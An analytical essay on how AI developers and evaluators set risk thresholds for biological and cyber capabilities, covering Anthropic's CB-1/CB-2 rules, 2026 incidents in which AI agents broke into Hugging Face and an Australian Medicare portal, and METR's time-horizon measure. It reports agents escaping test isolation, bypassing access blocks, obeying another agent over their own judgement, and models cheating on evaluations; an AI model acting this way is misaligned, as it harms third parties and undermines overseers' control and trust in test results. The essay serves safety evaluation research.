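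Under this rule, weak tests lead to more caution. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the developer considers danger ruled out only below 1%. Its test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If the test raises no alarm, the chance of danger falls only to 1.2%, so the developer must apply the safeguards whatever the result. If the test caught 95% of dangerous models, the absence of an alarm would bring the chance down to 0.6%, and the developer could skip the safeguards. The developer therefore has a reason to pay for better tests. If the rule instead required proof of danger, a developer with poor tests would rarely have to do anything.

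The rule also fits the results of the knowledge tests. Once models matched the best virologists on these tests, the tests could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, and in May 2025 the novice trial had not yet begun.

The trial's participants were a reasonable match for the people in Anthropic's threshold, which currently refers to those with "basic technical backgrounds" such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Most participants were undergraduates, and about four in five were from scientific or technical fields. The AI group had Opus 4 from the first day. The lack of a large effect is therefore weak evidence that the alarm over Opus 4 was false. But a company that acts whenever it can't rule out danger should expect some false alarms, and one doesn't show that the rule is too strict.

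Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. It did so on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release for which it first had to apply that standard. It argued that the biological threat depends on large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a "universal jailbreak" (a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone) than from theft. This reasoning is plausible for novices, but Anthropic was redefining adequate security just before it had to provide it.

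### Known weapons and novel ones

Novices making a known weapon are only part of the danger. In March 2025 Anthropic added a separate threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. After a general rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2.

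A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Until May 2026, the CB-2 definition centred on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company policies.

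The current definition of CB-2 is based on whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. It describes a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading programmes. Without advanced AI, this team would still have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading experts to design and deploy such a weapon. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of the expert and still do the whole job.

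ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic describes this as a clarification. The new wording is easier to turn into a test, since evaluators could compare a team that has the model with one that has the specialist. But it can change the result. Suppose a model cuts a team's work from five years to two but still can't solve the one problem that needs a leading expert. That model might well have crossed the old threshold because it gives significant help, but it doesn't cross the new one.

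In June 2026, two weeks after changing the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and concluded that the model had CB-1 capabilities but did not cross CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. That description is close to the old definition of CB-2. The timing alone doesn't prove that results from Mythos 5 prompted the new wording. Anthropic (2026) says in its version log that the new threshold better tracks "the threat model of concern". This is an argument about which danger matters, and Anthropic cites no test result for it in the log.

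The two thresholds also seem to have different burdens of proof. In 2025, doubt about the threshold for novices was enough to trigger the safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic had substantial doubt about CB-2 but still concluded that the model had not crossed it. An article on the news site gentic.news argues that measurement gaps bias such verdicts towards "not crossed" and proposes intermediate warning levels. The verdict made less practical difference than it suggests, because Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds anyway, as the article also notes.

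Anthropic's current policy would require only a modest change at CB-2. The company promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and work on the most worrying routes to a weapon. It thinks this level probably needs much stronger security, enough to keep well-resourced attackers from stealing the weights, but includes that only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

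Later assessments have relied on comparisons between models. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as a CB-1 model and judged that its chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5, so it applied the same ASL-3 protections as for an earlier model, Opus 4.8. This saves work, but the conclusion depends on an uncertain judgement about Mythos 5. The tests are also less informative now. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of independent notes on Claude Mythos Preview's system card from April 2026, reports that the model had reached the top of the scale on many concrete evaluations, so Anthropic's conclusions about risk involved judgement calls.

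### The precautions in practice

A tripwire is useful only if the precaution it triggers works. In August 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, over 11 months, Anthropic's classifiers had not covered 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its risk report and downgraded the verdict it had reached in February. Contractors are a much smaller and better-known group than the public, so the number of exchanges overstates the danger. Still, the gap shows that the ASL-3 announcement did not mean the filters were on everywhere.

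Precautions also produce false alarms. Hardly anyone who asks a model about biology wants a weapon, so most of the people blocked by even an accurate classifier will be legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce such errors. The company continued to block work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology. If nearly all the removed blocks were mistakes, the change removed little protection, but outsiders can't tell from the 85% figure whether they were.

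The most direct evidence about skilled users comes from attempted misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support developing biological weapons. In one, a scientist was preparing a grant application for research on altering a virus, and Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body. Anthropic banned the accounts. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* quotes the company as saying the cases "provide evidence of capability" but can't show that anyone would use that capability for a weapon. Anthropic also couldn't say that the scientists intended harm, since vaccine research can look much the same.

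As with AI's other near misses, nobody can say how close these cases came to disaster, and they include only activity Anthropic detected. But they involve people with expertise, whom the novice trial left out. Anthropic says that older models such as Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research but that its newer ones can, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less powerful recent model, gives limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but it was uncertain about the effect on people with more expertise. A trial that gave trained biologists a harmless but difficult design problem, with and without a current model, would be much more relevant to CB-2 than another knowledge test or novice trial.

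## Cyber attack capability: what the thresholds showed before the incidents of 2026

Cybersecurity researchers can now check their thresholds against real events, while biosecurity researchers still have no known AI-enabled attack to use. In June and July 2026, AI agents broke into an Australian government website and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, without being told to. Neither break-in was a catastrophe. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had all published warnings about cyber ability beforehand, so we can check which warnings came first and whether they concerned what went wrong.

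### What the thresholds and tests measure

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cyber levels. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. This was a precaution, as it had been with ChatGPT agent in biology.

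OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach the Critical level. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal. As with OpenAI's other Critical levels, safeguards must be in place during development, not just before release.

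Google DeepMind tests how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact cyber attacks, according to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold in 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro also reached it. In February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. The currency-crisis models allowed 24 months for a crisis to follow a signal, but Google DeepMind's threshold has no deadline, so these alerts can't be classed as false alarms however long they stay on.

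AISI tracks how quickly AI cyber capability is rising, but it doesn't set thresholds for companies. One of its measures is the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains the method. AISI runs each model on a set of self-contained problems in finding and exploiting security weaknesses. To measure the length of these problems, it timed human experts on over a third of them and uses expert estimates for the rest. It then estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes. METR uses a similar measure for software tasks in general.

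In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Models would take a little over three years to go from 16-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks at the slower rate, and just under two at the faster one. Leaving out any one model moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it didn't depend on a single unusual model.

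Two newer models then beat both trends. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and did so on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. AISI could not tell whether these models marked the start of a faster trend. Its longest task takes 12 hours, so it had no task hard enough to show where the models begin to fail. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, and without that limit the success rates are too high to calculate a task length.

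AISI's other main measure is "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network that ends with control of the whole network. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's first report on the model, estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

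The simulated network has no active defenders, and the model starts with access to it. AISI therefore warned that its results don't show how models would fare against defended systems in the real world.

### The order of warnings and events

The table includes two warnings that only OpenAI's staff could see at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | Warning | OpenAI treats a model as High in cyber for the first time |
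| April | Warning | Claude Mythos Preview becomes the first model to finish the 32-step attack |
| Late May | Internal warning | An OpenAI team sees an agent with internet access it should not have |
| 18 June | Event | An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal without authorisation |
| 27 June | Internal warning | OpenAI traces a security alert to agents in a cyber test, and lets the test continue |
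| 11–13 July | Event | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Event | AISI finds that agents in one of its own tests have targeted real people and organisations |
| 7 August | Warning | OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra is Critical |
| 1 September | Warning | OpenAI declares Astra Critical |

The High rating came about five months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the first completed simulation about three months before it. Both announcements about the Critical level came afterwards.

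Incidents can also take a long time to become public. OpenAI did not notify the Australian government about its agent's access to the Medicare portal until 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the incident two weeks later and said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it. Anyone outside OpenAI who compared warnings with events in August would have missed this incident.

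### Which models acted, and how OpenAI had rated them

OpenAI's agents were taking a difficult cybersecurity test in an isolated environment when they gained access to the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

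Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had built for internal research and never meant to release. In its technical report, OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading public model at the time. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The description gives no earlier cyber rating. The break-in happened during OpenAI's test of the model's cyber ability, while the company was collecting the evidence that a rating would depend on.

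OpenAI's system for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on these tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part. Some agents running on it reached a Hugging Face server and copied a small amount of private data. OpenAI confirms in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed the model as High, not Critical. The agents in the test ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to the public version.

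Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but on 19 July another model in Astra's family gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems during a separate test. The later stages of training shape much of a model's behaviour, and that model's later training differed from Astra's, so its actions are weak evidence about Astra.

Much less is public about the Medicare incident. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) describes the system only as a "research model". The model was answering a question about public spending on medicines, not taking a cybersecurity test. When the portal blocked its access to some information, it bypassed the restriction and reached non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files held aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI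 found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

AISI's own incident involved two public models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran one security challenge 122 times, and in ten runs an agent took action against real people or organisations on the live internet, according to AISI (2026). It counted 19 such actions, most by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had internet access to download tools, and OpenAI points out that nobody had told them explicitly how they could and could not use it. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI accepted its design had partly enabled the behaviour but said it was still surprised.

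GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore the only OpenAI model in these incidents with a known earlier rating. The model that did most of the damage may not have been rated before the incidents.

### Scoring the warnings about ability

The public indicators did fairly well at predicting, months ahead, that AI agents would be able to break into real, protected systems without human direction. In February, OpenAI said it was treating its models as capable of serious cyber operations. AISI had shown that the length of tasks models could complete was growing quickly and at an increasing rate, and that a model could carry out a long attack from start to finish. By July, agents had attacked the real systems of a technology company.

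A single hit is very little evidence, though. Five hits out of five support only a hit rate above 55%, and by the same reasoning one out of one supports only a hit rate above 5%. The other incidents don't add much, because they took place within a few weeks and some involved the same model. Two of the three also happened in tests where the testers had removed safeguards.

The High level was also of limited use for distinguishing one model from another. OpenAI applied it in February and was still applying it to GPT-5.6 Sol in July. If every new flagship model is rated High, the likelihood ratio among those models is 1, and a developer can't use the rating to decide which of them to watch or when. The rating can still justify a general increase in precautions.

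It is harder to decide whether OpenAI should have reached the Critical level before July. The agents found previously unknown flaws and attacked well-protected systems without human guidance, which is close to the wording of the Critical level. But the definition requires working attacks on "many" important systems, or a successful attack from a single broad goal. The agents in July also pooled the work and computing power of tests that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that this let them do far more than any one agent might have achieved alone. A threshold can therefore be accurate for one model and still underestimate what a large group of its copies can do.

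Even the eventual decision about Astra involved judgement. In OpenAI's tests, Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that. Expert assessors then watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, also found a sharp improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category. These results are compatible, since a model can break into several well-protected systems and still fail on most of them, but the judgement then depends heavily on what the assessors count as "many".

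### Measuring whether models stay within their limits

The agents had the ability to break into Hugging Face, but they did so because they were trying to pass a test. According to OpenAI, a main cause was that agents looked for answers online, kept working on tasks that seemed impossible and adopted goals from one another. At least one agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to. A few others refused to take part.

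None of the cyber thresholds measured this tendency. OpenAI's levels concern what a model can do. Google DeepMind lists its cyber levels under misuse, which covers people using a model for an attack, and treats misalignment in a separate section with levels for stealth, situational awareness and AI research. The whole industry takes a similar approach. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the cyber threshold as the point at which a model's capabilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. A less capable model would not reach such a threshold, even if it often ignored its instructions.

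AISI had a relevant measure, but it published the results on 21 July, after the break-in. It counted a model as cheating in a cybersecurity test if the model took an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to complete the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Every model that AISI tested tried it at least occasionally. At these rates, a developer would not need rare-event statistics to find the behaviour. No company had promised to take a precaution at any particular rate, so the measure was an indicator without a threshold.

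After the incident, OpenAI built a test with decoys. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and watched whether they tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

OpenAI modelled its decoys on the incident it had just investigated, and had meanwhile trained Astra to respect restrictions. A model may learn to avoid one kind of violation without learning to avoid another. Astra's system card reports a smaller improvement in a broader test, a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results show. If a model committed no violations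 in 100 tests, the result would still be consistent with a true rate of about 3%, by the rule of three.

The decoy test counted attempts, but the harm also depends on how often attempts succeed. Consider a hypothetical case in which two models each try a forbidden attack in 20% of runs. If the older model succeeds in one attempt out of four and the newer one in three out of four, they complete attacks in 5% and 15% of runs, so the newer model is more dangerous even though it tries equally often. A limit on the rate of attempts would therefore have to become stricter as models become more capable.

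The conditions of the test matter at least as much as the choice of model. OpenAI found that a model's rate of attacks on surrounding systems could drop more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. The difficulty of the task also seems to matter. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed with each other during the break-in. An evaluator who used only solvable tasks might have seen little of the behaviour. A threshold for exceeding authorised scope would therefore have to specify the tasks, permissions and safeguards as well as a percentage.

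### Whether the warnings worked

The best evidence that OpenAI's thresholds worked as tripwires is its response to Astra, which it restricted before it had proof that the model had reached the Critical level. On 7 August, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out that level, OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It had also begun monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training. It delayed parts of Astra's development, then released the model with more limited access to its advanced cyber abilities.

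*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists both the July break-in and Astra's possible Critical level as reasons for strengthening OpenAI's safeguards. Some of the most burdensome precautions, including a two-week pause in certain training, came after the break-in. Nobody can tell how strictly OpenAI would have applied its threshold to Astra without it.

The case that the thresholds missed the danger is stronger for the Hugging Face break-in itself. High requires safeguards before release, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. Even a correct High rating would not have required the company to apply its public safeguards to that model in an internal test. The evaluators had removed some of them on purpose, because a model that refuses to attack can't show its full ability. The threshold's precautions were meant to stop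 outsiders from misusing a finished product, but no outsider had used this unfinished model. After its own incident, AISI described this as "a shift in the risk landscape", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

OpenAI had warnings about the behaviour. In late May one of its teams saw an agent communicating with others and using the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June responders traced a security alert to agents in the same kind of test that later led to the break-in, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal software service. It fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes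 that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some should have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI's investigators also found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and communicated without permission during a training run that contributed to the internal model. In principle, OpenAI could have plotted both rates during training. But before treating them as indicators, one would need to know how often they also rose in training runs that led to no incident. Outside researchers couldn't fill this gap because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. Their analysis therefore left out the signals of May and June.

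OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running. But OpenAI had already studied the incident and, for its review, had improved the monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour involved, so this back-test probably overstates how well the monitor would do against something new.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that resembles a tripwire on behaviour. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule might have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in, if OpenAI had classed the alert of 27 June as severe enough. The company is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

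A behavioural tripwire gives much less notice than a capability threshold. OpenAI estimates that its monitor would have given a little over a day's notice, whereas the High rating came five months ahead. A day is enough time to stop a test but not to build a secure environment for one. Capability thresholds are still useful for deciding when to start building that environment, provided the precautions cover internal testing as well as release.

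## Task length as an indicator: METR's time horizon

In 2025, METR proposed measuring AI ability by task length, and AISI later applied a similar measure to cyber attacks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR mainly tests software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, skills that an AI system would need to help with AI research. A rising horizon is therefore a warning that models may soon carry out long technical projects on their own.

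The horizon measures a task's difficulty. An agent can usually finish a task several times faster than a person, so a model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work unattended for 12 hours.

### How METR calculates the horizon

METR first times people on the tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and asks them to work as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If three people succeed in 60, 90 and 135 minutes, the length is the cube root of 60 × 90 × 135, which is 90 minutes.

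The model then attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR plots the success rate against task length and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If t is the length of a task, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The fitting procedure chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β shows how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

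METR estimates that h is about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a β of about 0.6 roughly matches the results. On a one-hour task, (1/12)^0.6 is about 0.23, so the model should succeed with probability 1/(1 + 0.23), or about 82% of the time. On a 24-hour task, it should succeed about 40% of the time. The 80% horizon, the task length at which p is 0.8, is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 1 hour 10 minutes.

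For some tasks, METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 66 tasks in the current set that take people less than a minute, and 162 longer ones. Only 96 of the longer ones have measured lengths.

### Did progress speed up, or did the test change?

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR reported a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. At first sight, progress had become more than twice as fast. But METR had also expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228, and the two figures cover different periods. METR (2026) gives doubling times for both sets of tasks, which makes it possible to separate the two changes:

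| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the old tasks, the doubling time for models since 2024 was already 109 days. About four-fifths of the drop from 196 to 89 days therefore comes from looking only at recent models, and the rest from changing the test. This is reasonable evidence that progress on these tasks accelerated, although the estimates since 2024 depend on few models and the two columns don't cover exactly the same ones.

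The new test also changed the scores of old models. OpenAI's original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, so the measured improvement from one to the other grew from 26-fold to 61-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR still considers the new set better, partly because it contains more long tasks.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. Its fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but hardly changed the trend. Poleg, who tracks METR's corrected results, gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. At that rate, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress.

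Other reasonable choices, such as which tasks to include, would change the horizon more. METR has published some of its tasks, and a model might have seen them in training. When METR (2026) left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few research-engineering tasks account for nearly all of the difference. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at that kind of work. But Opus 4.6 would have crossed a 10-hour tripwire on the full set of tasks but not on the private tasks alone.

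Estimates of task length are also imprecise. METR calculates that 80% of its expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might reduce the Opus 4.6 figure by 25–40%, but METR is very unsure how large the effect is. One of the method's main authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

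*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) questions whether equal increases in the horizon mean equal increases in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and compared this with the time people needed. Longer tasks were harder overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes, human time was almost unrelated to difficulty. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They also found that METR's published horizons, once rescaled, almost exactly match a general measure of ability across all the tasks. METR's chart may therefore reliably show which models are better, and by roughly how much, even where the hours on its axis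 are misleading.

### Running out of hard tasks

The expanded test has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five. None takes more than 30 hours. METR released this version on 29 January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could do almost everything in it. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

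A test with too few hard tasks gives unstable results because locating the point where success drops to 50% requires failures. Suppose a model passes 14 of 20 tasks that each take 16 hours. With a slope of 0.6, the formula puts its horizon at about 66 hours. If it passes two more, the estimate rises to about 160 hours. Both figures are extrapolated from the 16-hour tasks, without testing the model on tasks as long as 60 hours.

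Saturation is a particularly awkward failure for a warning sign because it happens just when models become strong enough to worry about. A developer with a tripwire at a 40-hour time horizon would have had reliable readings while its models were far below that level, but not as they approached it. Biology tests had the same problem once models reached the top of the scale.

Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending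 on how it treated the cheating.

Counting every attempt that involved cheating as a failure probably makes the estimate too low, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out can also bias the estimate, because a model may cheat mainly on the tasks it finds hardest. A developer would have to choose a rule before seeing the results, or it could pick whichever one kept its model below the threshold.

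The cheating may have been a more useful warning than the time horizon. It made the horizon hard to calculate, and it was closely related to the behaviour that caused the Hugging Face break-in, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part. METR published its findings on 26 June, about two weeks before the break-in. One case can't show how often cheating in tests precedes something worse.

METR has since changed what it tests. In September 2026, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and an exercise in assessing conceptual arguments (METR, 2026).

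METR published a broader update on 20 November. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests contain much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

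### Half the time is not reliable enough for most work

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about ten times as long as its 80% horizon. Which figure is more useful depends on the risk being assessed. Someone looking for software flaws can let a model fail repeatedly, because one success may be enough and is easy to check. A company that wants a model to run a research project unsupervised needs much higher reliability.

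In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord considers whether the gap exists because an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. Success rates would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 that would be nearly four hours, but METR's curve gives little more than one. This is partly because the model occasionally fails very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed everything under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

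A 50% success rate is also an average over tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between them. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours under the original test. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only some of the failures. A user who could tell in advance which tasks the model can do would get far more from it than you would expect from the average.

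### What happened when people used the models

METR ran a randomised trial in 2025 to measure how much AI helped experienced developers. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Using early-2025 models made them 19% slower, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, which summarises METR's work. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had.

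One of the best models of that period, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. The results are less contradictory than they look, because METR's task lengths come from people who have never seen the code, whereas the developers in the trial had years of experience with theirs. A task that takes a newcomer two hours may take the project's maintainer 20 minutes, so the model can save less time. The maintainer also has to read and correct whatever the model produces.

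In the follow-up, which METR reported in February 2026, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, as the control group required, and some held back tasks for which they would have wanted it. The results suggested that AI sped developers up, but METR considered them unreliable. If developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will underestimate the benefit. But their reluctance to work without AI is not good evidence that the benefit is large, because developers in the first trial badly misjudged their own speed.

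Neither trial directly tests whether the horizon predicts usefulness. To do that, researchers would have to assign developers models with different horizons and see whether those with longer-horizon models finished sooner.

Passing an automatic test is also easier than producing work that someone will accept. Project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), another summary of METR's research. Their reasons included poor code quality and failure to follow the project's conventions. If half of passing work were unacceptable at every task length, a model's acceptance rate could never exceed 50%. But maintainers also reject code written by people, so a fair comparison would have them judge both without knowing who wrote which.

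The best evidence from everyday work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

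METR's formula can convert these percentages into a rough horizon. If the typical lengths for the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. The October figure is far below the 16 hours or more that METR reported for Mythos Preview in May, but the increase implies a doubling time of about five months, not much slower than METR's trend. METR's horizon seems to predict the pace of improvement on real work much better than the level of performance.

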